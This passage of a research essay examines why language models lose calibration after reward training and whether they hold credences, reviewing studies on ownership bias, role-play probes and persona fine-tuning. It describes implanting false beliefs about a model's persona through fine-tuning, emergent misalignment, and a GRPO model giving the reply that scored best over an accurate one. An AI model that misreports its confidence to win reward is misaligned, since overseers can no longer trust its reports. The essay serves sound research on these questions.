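The remaining problem is that how often an answer appears in text can differ from how often it is true. The best reply is that calibration tests use answer keys, and their prompts usually resemble text from an answer key or a reference work, which is mostly right. A model that recognises such text is uncertain because it doesn't know what the key contains, unlike in the example above. Log loss then favours giving each answer a probability equal to how often the key contains it, across questions that look alike to the model. Because the key is right, the answer is true equally often, so calibration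 to the text is also calibration to the truth.

A second part of the reply is that writers who are wrong tend to make different mistakes, while those who are right agree. This helps explain why a model's most probable answer is often correct, but not why its probability matches its accuracy, since in the example scattered mistakes made the model underconfident by 34 points. The reliability of answer keys must therefore account for most of the calibration. That explanation leaves open how well calibrated base models are where reliable and unreliable writers mix, and it doesn't rule out miscalibration from mistakes that most writers share.

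### Scattered errors and shared errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much differences among errors help a model favor correct solutions. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%.

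| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The smaller models scored low on random errors partly because they assigned probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the training text. The largest model favoured the truth by nine points when the errors were random, but not when they all followed one rule. Log loss can't account for these nine points, because its minimum is at 50%. They must depend on what is easier for the network to learn. Relative to its training text, the model is slightly miscalibrated in favour of the truth.

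Random errors give the correct solution a much larger advantage when it is compared with each wrong solution separately rather than with all of them together. Each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over 12 wrong ones, each wrong one gets only about 4%. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with the single wrong one in the training text, the largest model favoured the correct one in 87.4% of cases. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov used such comparisons to argue that models filter out a false system more strongly the more complex it is. He withdrew this claim after the total probability of the wrong solutions did not show the same trend.

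The advantage also disappears if the model can learn to predict which wrong answer will appear. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 55–57% when errors were random and 43–45% when a digit in the problem determined which error the text contained. Krestnikov could not tell whether these models had moved towards the false answers or had only become less confident in their arithmetic.

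When errors follow one rule, the model's preference depends mostly on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. The model gave it somewhat less probability than the truth even when the two were equally frequent, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

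Common misconceptions, the subject of the TruthfulQA benchmark, are the everyday counterpart of a shared false rule. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering language models, uses the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often reply "Gillette", probably because their training text contains advertising slogans. We can predict such errors from log loss wherever most writers repeat the same mistake, without assuming anything about what the model believes.

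However, TruthfulQA scores measure this effect imperfectly. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the benchmark's truthful answers are longer and more hedged than its false ones, and that a simple classifier could use this difference in style to reach an AUROC of 0.731. Longer strings also tend to have lower total probabilities, so when researchers score answers by the probability of their wording, a model may favour a falsehood because it is short rather than because it is popular. The benchmark's creators now recommend a version in which the model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one.

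### The same answer from a different speaker

An experimenter can change the speaker in a conversation while keeping the answer the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six chat models MMLU questions, each paired with one of its four options as the answer. They placed the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, then measured the model's confidence that the answer was correct. They repeated this for every option, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right in each position.

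| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

In all six models and by all three measures, confidence was higher when an answer was presented as the model's own than when it was presented as the user's. For stated percentages, the difference was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. Confidence was also higher for the model's supposed own answers in GPT-5.2, by 8 to 22 points. Confidence across the four options should total 100%, but depending on the measure, it averaged 135–243% when the answers were presented as the user's and 198–315% when they were presented as the model's.

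Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and contrast it with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would have produced the opposite result. They suggest that the model in effect trusts its own process for producing answers. The test can't establish this, because the researchers supplied the answers, most of which the model would not have chosen. The wording also differed slightly. For stated percentages, one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer".

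The design may exaggerate the fault because it placed wrong options in the model's own turn three times out of four. In ordinary use, the answer in that turn is one the model chose, and on MMLU its choices are right more often than not, so higher confidence in them would usually be justified. On an open-ended version of MMLU, the differences were smaller, at 7.5 to 19.6 points, but ECE was still higher for the model's own answers.

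The objectives alone don't predict an ownership bias, because neither log loss nor expected reward contains a term for who gave an answer. Log loss would produce the effect if people in the training text usually stand by their own answers and judge other people's more critically. Reward training would add to it if raters or reward models prefer an assistant that sounds sure of itself, as reward models did in the experiments described earlier. Neither explanation requires the model to have beliefs of its own.

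The result also limits what sharpening can explain. Moving an answer from one turn to the other removes part of the overconfidence without changing the network's weights, so that part can't be a fixed distortion that applies to every judgment of the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not run this comparison on the base models, so their results don't show whether post-training created the bias or the models already had it.

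### Playing a character

A prompt can also ask the model to speak as someone else. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 reported higher confidence when answering as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, but their accuracy hardly changed. Log loss explains why models associate confident language with experts. It would also lead a model that fully imitated a layperson to make a layperson's mistakes, as in the example with two kinds of writer, but these models did not. Post-training may have rewarded correct answers in every role, but the results don't test that explanation.

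In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether playing a character changes anything in a model besides its words. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and their 15 characters were ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have accepted and another 120 false statements, on the same topics, that the person would have rejected. The statements Darwin would have accepted included the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light.

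The researchers trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones in the model's hidden states. They scaled its output so that false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1. They also ran two tests of the model's commitment to the false claims. In one, they had the model assert a claim, replied that many experts disagree, and counted how often the model defended the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

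They compared three kinds of training. The lightest was supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. A longer procedure, Open Character Training, used DPO to favour responses that fit a written description of the character, then fine-tuned the model on the character's descriptions of itself. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many others.

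| Training | Change in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning the model in character changed what it said, and it identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe score barely changed. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin replied that he was not a physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Politeness doesn't fully explain why the models backed down like this, because in 65% of cases the same models defended claims that were true and accepted at the time.

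The other two rows are harder to compare. The emergent misalignment tests used different statements, and their probe score is for claims that deny atrocities or endorse the perpetrators. The +0.12 for Open Character Training also appears elsewhere in the paper as the difference between accepted and rejected false claims at layer 30. Around that layer, the base model's probe does no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe works well, the same difference is 0.20 for Open Character Training and −0.03 for fine-tuning in character. The layer 56 result is better evidence that the longer procedure changed more than the model's words.

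A model that has learned to write as Darwin by minimising log loss should assert what Darwin would have asserted, but we can't predict its probe score from this. The type of loss doesn't explain the differences in probe score either, because fine-tuning in character and the training that produces emergent misalignment both minimise log loss on example responses. The first hardly moved the score and the second moved it most, so the difference must come from the examples and how the network generalises from them.

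Sturgeon and colleagues propose that fine-tuning in character points the model to a role it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes its picture of the world. This adds an assumption about speakers, but a weaker one would explain the low rate of defence: the network's knowledge of modern science still influences its predictions when it writes as someone who lacked that knowledge.

The probe does not measure belief directly, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. Its scores modestly predicted which claims the model would defend. The model defended about 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The experiments show how a change of speaker affects a model's assertions and hidden states, but they did not measure the calibration of its probabilities.

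### What a model has read about its own persona

Chat models normally speak as a named assistant, a character that the training text can describe. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* uses this fact to distinguish two possibilities. The network might predict what the character Qwen3 would say, including the character's mistakes, or it might use everything it has learned to pursue the character's goals, such as being honest and harmless.

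The researchers generated about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false. In one set, Qwen3 believes that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it uses zinc. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text. None of the documents showed Qwen3 making the mistake in its own words. The researchers then asked the model about the supposed error and about the enzyme itself, under system prompts that called it Qwen3, called it Claude or gave it no name.

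Under every prompt, the model reported that Qwen3 has the false belief. It also asserted the falsehood itself more often when the prompt identified it as Qwen3, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play as Qwen3. The effect was moderate for harmless errors like this one, with some exceptions. The model much less often asserted harmful falsehoods, such as the claim that the toxic gas nickel carbonyl can't form at room temperature. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model reported that Qwen3 was mistaken but did not repeat the mistake.

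A related test concerned Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. The researchers trained the model on documents about events of 2025 and documents stating that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. The model then refused to answer questions about these events 17% of the time when told to role-play as Qwen3, 5–6% when the prompt named it as Qwen3, and 2% when the prompt named it as Claude. The Qwen3 persona usually gave answers that the documents implied it could not know.

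Minimizing log loss on these documents directly teaches the model only to repeat their claims that Qwen3 holds a belief and that the belief is false. Predicting that the model will assert the falsehood when it speaks as Qwen3 requires a further assumption, that it uses descriptions of a speaker to predict that speaker's words. Pretraining encourages this because an article about a person's opinions helps to predict what that person will say. The persona selection model makes a broader assumption of this kind about how assistants behave.

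That assumption doesn't fit all the results. A description in the prompt should help to predict a speaker at least as much as one in the training data, but it had no effect on the model's own assertions. The effect was also weaker for harmful claims, which suggests that something besides prediction of the speaker affected the results. The researchers mention safety training and the lower plausibility of the harmful claims as possible causes. They had expected a much stronger effect and regard the experiment as a negative result overall. They conclude that the model mostly behaves as if it were Qwen3.

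They also give another possible explanation for the positive results. Developers train chat models to follow system prompts, so the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like the Qwen3 described in its training data. It could do this without any general tendency to predict its own persona. They propose testing this explanation by training the model to identify as Qwen3 without a system prompt and then repeating the questions.

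As a side effect, fine-tuning the model on a new fact made it more confident about other facts it had not yet seen, but no more accurate. Narrow training text could explain this regardless of which speaker the model was predicting, as it could for the instruction tuning discussed earlier.

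## Whether anything is left for a claim about where credence lies

Some people explain the decline in calibration by what a model believes. One reader of OpenAI's GPT-4 figure took it to mean that the RLHF model exaggerates its probabilities because it thinks doing so will earn more reward. This assumes that something in the model has a degree of belief and that the output misreports it. In other explanations, the belief is elsewhere or doesn't exist.

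### Four candidates

A model's credences might lie in the base model's predictive distribution. On this view, if a base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 when asked for the capital of France, then 0.95 is its degree of belief that the capital is Paris. Researchers who read confidence from answer probabilities often assume something like this. Keeling and Street quote one team that treats the probability of the top answers as a kind of confidence measure. If this view is right, reward training either changes the model's credences or stops its output from expressing them.

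Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, instead attribute beliefs to a character. In their account, which comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many real and fictional people, and post-training refines one character, the Assistant. They compare the network to an author writing a story. They question attributing beliefs to the network, but think it sensible to discuss the beliefs of a character in the story.

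They don't claim that this idea is new. Since 2022, other writers have described base models as simulators, comparing the network to the laws of physics and its characters to things that obey those laws. The same network can continue a speech by someone who thinks the Earth is flat and then a geology lecture, so there may be no answer to what the network itself believes about the Earth's shape. On this view, overconfidence after reward training is a trait of the Assistant character.

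Credence could also lie in an internal state that the outputs reflect imperfectly. The main evidence is that probes can predict from hidden states, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street point out two gaps in this evidence. A state can carry information about truth without being a belief, for example if a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. And a state that marks a statement as true or false doesn't necessarily include a degree of confidence. If credence lies in such a state, reward training might leave it intact and distort only how the outputs reflect it.

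Finally, a model may have no credences. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of tracks in the snow. A person can learn about the local wildlife from them, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. If language models are like the snow, their probabilities can still be too high, but the models would not be overconfident, because they would have no credences.

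More than one of these candidates can have credences at once. Marks and colleagues predict that training the Assistant to use archaic names for birds will raise the network's "credence" that the Assistant lives in the 19th century. In that case the network has a credence about the Assistant, which has its own credences about the world.

### What Keeling and Street claim

Keeling and Street make three claims about the practice of attributing credences to language models.

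Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean these attributions literally. "The model is 75% confident" can't just be shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence about films and capitals, not only about the next token. It also can't just be a name for a useful number extracted from the model, because researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own.

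Their metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. By credences they mean mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour, not numbers that merely summarise a pattern of choices, as in much of economics. The case for such states is an inference to the best explanation. If a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe the layout, degrees of confidence about that space might explain how. But the model might also do this using statistical patterns in language.

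Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. A stated percentage is one random draw from several that the model could have written. The spread of sampled answers depends on the temperature and on rules for discarding unlikely tokens, both of which the user chooses. They suggest that a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded is the least arbitrary setting, because it reflects the probabilities learned in training.

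This suggestion can lead to a circular argument about the RLHF policy whose calibration Kadavath and colleagues repaired by setting the temperature to 2.5. If we use calibration to decide that the policy's real credences are its probabilities at 2.5 rather than at 1, we can't then cite their calibration as a discovery about what the model believes.

### Whether a token probability can be a strength of belief

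Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to derive credences from token probabilities. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". After doing the same for replies that dissent, the researcher calculates the model's credence in p as

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model gives 50% probability to "Yes", 10% to other ways of agreeing, 20% to ways of disagreeing, and 20% to replies that do neither, such as declining to discuss the topic. Its credence is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

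Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it, partly because replies such as "probably" and "unlikely" also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies so that they can check whether a model's hedges match its credence, as a rational speaker's should.

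Keeling and Street also object that a model can give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently. For example, "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" may produce different credences in the same proposition. The definition fixes one wording, but this doesn't explain why that wording should reveal what the model believes.

An example from Marks and colleagues raises a more basic difficulty. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute the "No" to a strong bias towards that answer on yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. A credence calculated from the probability of that "No" would imply that the model doubted a sum it had just confirmed.

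Reward training can produce a similar mismatch by rewarding it. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the model trained with GRPO was almost certain to reply "No" about answers that were right 44% of the time, because "No" earned more reward. By the formula, its credence in those answers was about 1%.

Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition to "revealed belief" and say that it would fail for a model that lies. The GRPO result suggests that the formula also gives the wrong credence for a model that favours the reply that scores best, even if the model doesn't lie.

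### Forecasts and choices

A comment in an online discussion of OpenAI's figure makes the general point that, for most agents, the probability of saying yes differs from the probability they give to yes being correct. Someone who thinks A is 80% likely and B is 20% likely should say "A" every time when asked for one answer, or better still "probably A", rather than saying "B" one time in five.

A base model is unusual because these two probabilities can coincide. Log loss trains it to forecast text, so with a suitable prompt its output forecasts the answer, or at least the answer the text would contain. Reward training changes the output from a forecast into a choice of which answer to give.

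In the worked example, the policy with β = 1/3 gives answer A 89% of the time, although A is right only 70% of the time. If the 89% is just how often the policy chooses A, it needn't reflect a mistaken estimate of how likely A is to be right, and the poor calibration shows only that the 89% is no longer a forecast.

One participant in the discussion objected that the two probabilities should agree for a plain yes-or-no question, because a good reward would depend only on whether the answer is right. But the earlier theory showed that such a reward still favours giving the likelier answer every time.

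The distinction between forecasts and choices explains less about stated confidence. When a model writes "90%", it is choosing a response, and the best number to write depends on how the reward treats it. The comment predicted that stated probabilities would be about as good after RLHF as before. But in the six pairs of base and chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the chat models' stated percentages were generally worse calibrated. Reward models that give higher scores to high stated confidence could explain this, again without assuming that the chat models have beliefs.

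### The deflationary argument

If the training objectives explain the decline in calibration, the decline may say nothing about where credence lies. The full argument has five steps.

1. Log loss favours output probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, so a flexible model tends to become calibrated on questions like those in its training data.
2. A reward for good answers favours giving the best answer more often than it is right.
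3. Both explanations refer only to outputs, data, rewards and what the network can learn. Neither mentions anything that has beliefs.
4. Anyone who knows how developers trained a model should therefore expect the same decline under all four candidates.
5. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis.

It follows that the decline doesn't support any candidate over the others. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. Let D be the decline, T the known facts about training, and H₁ and H₂ two of the candidates. Then

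P(H₁ | D, T) / P(H₂ | D, T) = [ P(H₁ | T) / P(H₂ | T) ] × [ P(D | H₁, T) / P(D | H₂, T) ]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts with the opinions in the second column below and thinks that, given the training, a decline is 90% likely whichever candidate is true.

| Where credence lies | Opinion before | Chance of a decline | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | 30% | 90% | 30% |
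| Simulated speaker | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Internal state | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Nowhere | 20% | 90% | 20% |

Every likelihood ratio is 1, so observing the decline doesn't change the relative probabilities of the candidates. The same would be true if the chance of a decline were 10% for every candidate.

Reward training makes a decline in calibration likely whether credence lies in the speaker or in the distribution. Someone who ignores the training might expect an assistant character to be surer of itself than a text predictor, and put the chance of a decline at 80% if credence lies in the speaker and 40% if it lies in the distribution. Seeing the decline would then give a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the probability that credence lies in the speaker from 50% to 67%. Once she learns how reward training works, she should raise both chances to about 90%, so the decline no longer favors either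 view.

The chances don't have to be exactly equal for the argument to work. If they were 90% and 85%, the ratio would be 1.06, which would raise a probability of 50% only to about 51%.

The decline in calibration doesn't support the view that models have no credences either. Someone might prefer that view because it assumes less, but that preference belongs in their prior. The preference would also lose its force if credences best explained something else that models do.

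The argument needs more than the loss functions, because earlier experiments showed that narrow data, biased reward models and details of the algorithm also affect calibration. Including these makes the explanation longer, but it still doesn't refer to any belief held by the model.

### Whether the origin of a state settles what it is

Even if a model's probabilities are only the result of minimising a loss, it doesn't follow that they can't be beliefs. Natural selection explains why people usually perceive nearby objects accurately, and although that explanation refers to survival and reproduction rather than belief, a person who sees a bus coming still believes that a bus is coming.

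This reply refutes the stronger conclusion but not the deflationary argument, because that argument is about evidence. A model's calibration doesn't show where its credences are, just as the accuracy of human perception doesn't by itself show where in the brain perceptual beliefs are.

Hofweber and colleagues would dispute the reply, because they think the purpose of a state helps determine whether it is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a pretrained model are there to help predict text, so a false state that predicts text well serves its purpose. This holds even if the network represents the world, since a simple but inaccurate picture of the world might predict text better than an accurate one.

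They conclude that pretrained models generally have no beliefs. Models might acquire beliefs through fine-tuning for truthfulness, training on text selected for its truth, or a connection to the world through something like perception. If this is right, base models have well-calibrated probabilities that aren't beliefs, and a model may acquire beliefs during the same training that makes it look overconfident.

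The comparison with natural selection is a problem for this view. Accurate perception helps an animal reproduce, just as accurate representations help a network predict text. If being a means to another end stops the network's states from being beliefs, it is hard to see why human perceptual states should count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that related questions arise about how human minds connect to the truth, but don't try to answer them.

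Calibration tests also can't detect whether training text was selected for its truth. Two developers could train identical networks on the same encyclopaedia, one because its articles are true and the other because it was cheap, and both networks would end up with the same weights and calibration. If beliefs require text selected for its truth, the first network might have beliefs while the second has none.

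Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a model aiming at truth should have credences that obey the laws of probability, relying on a result by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 70% in a claim and 60% in its negation. Changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.045 whether or not the claim is true, so the original credences are needlessly inaccurate. But a reward for truthful answers doesn't score the model's credences this way. Training on it may lead the model to say true things without making its credences coherent. Chat models' confidence in four competing MMLU options did add up to well over 100%.

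### An internal state that the theory requires

The training-objective account itself refers to an internal state. In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, training can easily calibrate a model's answers only if the model can work out, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. Someone who thinks credence lies in an internal state might say that this state is the model's credence.

But the theory requires only information about the model's outputs. A model could predict that 70% of its responses will name Canberra without representing how likely Canberra is to be the capital of Australia. In a calibrated base model, the share of responses and the likelihood are equal, so they are easy to confuse.

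Reward training separates a model's probability of giving an answer from the credence it should have in that answer. The policy in the worked example answers A 89% of the time, so 89% would be a perfect prediction of its own behaviour but an overconfident credence that A is correct.

The evidence that models use such predictions is also indirect. The success of the add-ons described earlier suggests that the information is easy to obtain, but not that the model relies on it when answering. The reply shows that loss functions are an incomplete explanation, but it gives little support for a credence about the world.

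### Findings that seem to need a speaker

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that is harder to explain from the objectives. They wrote a user message that assigned one task to heads and another to tails and ended just before the result of the coin flip. In one version, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

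The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it tends to avoid, and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The post-trained model gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

This is a very poor forecast of a fair coin. If we count only heads and tails, the probabilities in the first example have an expected log loss of 2.25, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 50%. Sharpening doesn't explain the result, because the base model had no clear favourite to sharpen. The text was also part of the user's message, whereas post-training mainly shapes the Assistant's replies. To predict which side the model would favour, we have to know what the Assistant prefers and assume that this preference also affects other text.

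That result still doesn't show that the credence belongs to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations: the network itself may have acquired the preferences, it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. The result supports Keeling and Street's warning about desires, since a probability that changes with what the Assistant prefers is not purely a degree of belief.

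An assumption about speakers can be much weaker than a claim about credence. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, inferring who was writing reduced log loss, but the writer's identity was only a variable that helped the model predict text. Many findings about speakers require only such a variable. To support a claim about where credence lies, a character's supposed beliefs would have to predict something that this variable doesn't.

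It is also unclear how well the idea of a speaker fits current reasoning models. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that these models do something different from simply simulating a persona, and that a character shaped by huge amounts of RLVR won't resemble a person with the same quirks. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could make their account less complete. They have the impression that the account didn't become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they report no measurements.

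### Observations that would separate the candidates

Other observations could favour one candidate over another, because the candidates lead to different expectations about them.

| Finding after reward training | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Hidden states rank answers by correctness better than the outputs do | An internal state that the outputs report badly |
| Neither hidden states nor outputs still separate right answers from wrong ones | The distribution or nowhere, since no accurate estimate remains inside |
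| Overconfidence disappears when the same network writes as someone else | A simulated speaker |
| Overconfidence stays the same whoever is speaking | The distribution or an internal state |
| One internal estimate guides answers, stated confidence, bets and decisions to check | An internal state |
| Each of these behaviours follows a different estimate | Nowhere, since nothing plays the role of a credence |

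The ranking of the output probabilities is a weak test because, mathematically, reward training often preserves it. Better ranking in the hidden states is more informative. Xi and colleagues found that a probe of these states gave a better ranking than stated confidence did, but a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

On MMLU, the six chat models stayed much less calibrated than their base models even with the plain prompt. This is some evidence that the overconfidence doesn't belong only to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that outside a dialogue, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do, so if only the Assistant were overconfident, calibration should largely have recovered with the plain prompt.

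Suppose, for illustration, that this result had an 80% chance if the overconfidence affects the whole distribution and a 40% chance if it belongs to the speaker. The likelihood ratio would then be 2 in favour of the whole distribution. Someone who thinks the overconfidence belongs to the speaker could raise the 40% by assuming that the Assistant's traits leak into other text, as may have happened in the coin-flip experiment. But the more leakage she assumes, the less her claim differs from one about the whole distribution.

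An example from Marks and colleagues suggests a more precise test. Suppose that a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the topic comes up. The denial might use the same words in both cases, but only Alice would know the results. A follow-up question about 2022 could help distinguish the two, because Bob wouldn't know that answer either.

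Credences in Keeling and Street's sense help cause what an agent does, so the most direct test of an internal credence is whether one estimate guides several kinds of behaviour. A model with a credence of 70% in its answer should state about 70%, pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is right, and look the answer up when a mistake would be serious. When researchers had models place bets, they found cases in which a model bet against its own apparent belief, even among well-calibrated models.

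Other work, cited by Sturgeon and colleagues, suggests that some internal states do affect behaviour. In 2023, Li and colleagues made models more truthful by shifting their hidden states along a direction associated with truth. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning can implant false facts that behave much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

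Researchers could connect such results to calibration by finding an internal estimate of correctness in a base model and shifting it by the same amount before and after reward training. If, after reward training, the shift still changed the model's bets and its decisions to check, but hardly changed how often it gave each answer, that would be evidence that the credence is internal and the output distorts it. If the shift affected these behaviours only when the model spoke as the Assistant, that would be evidence that the credence belongs to the speaker.
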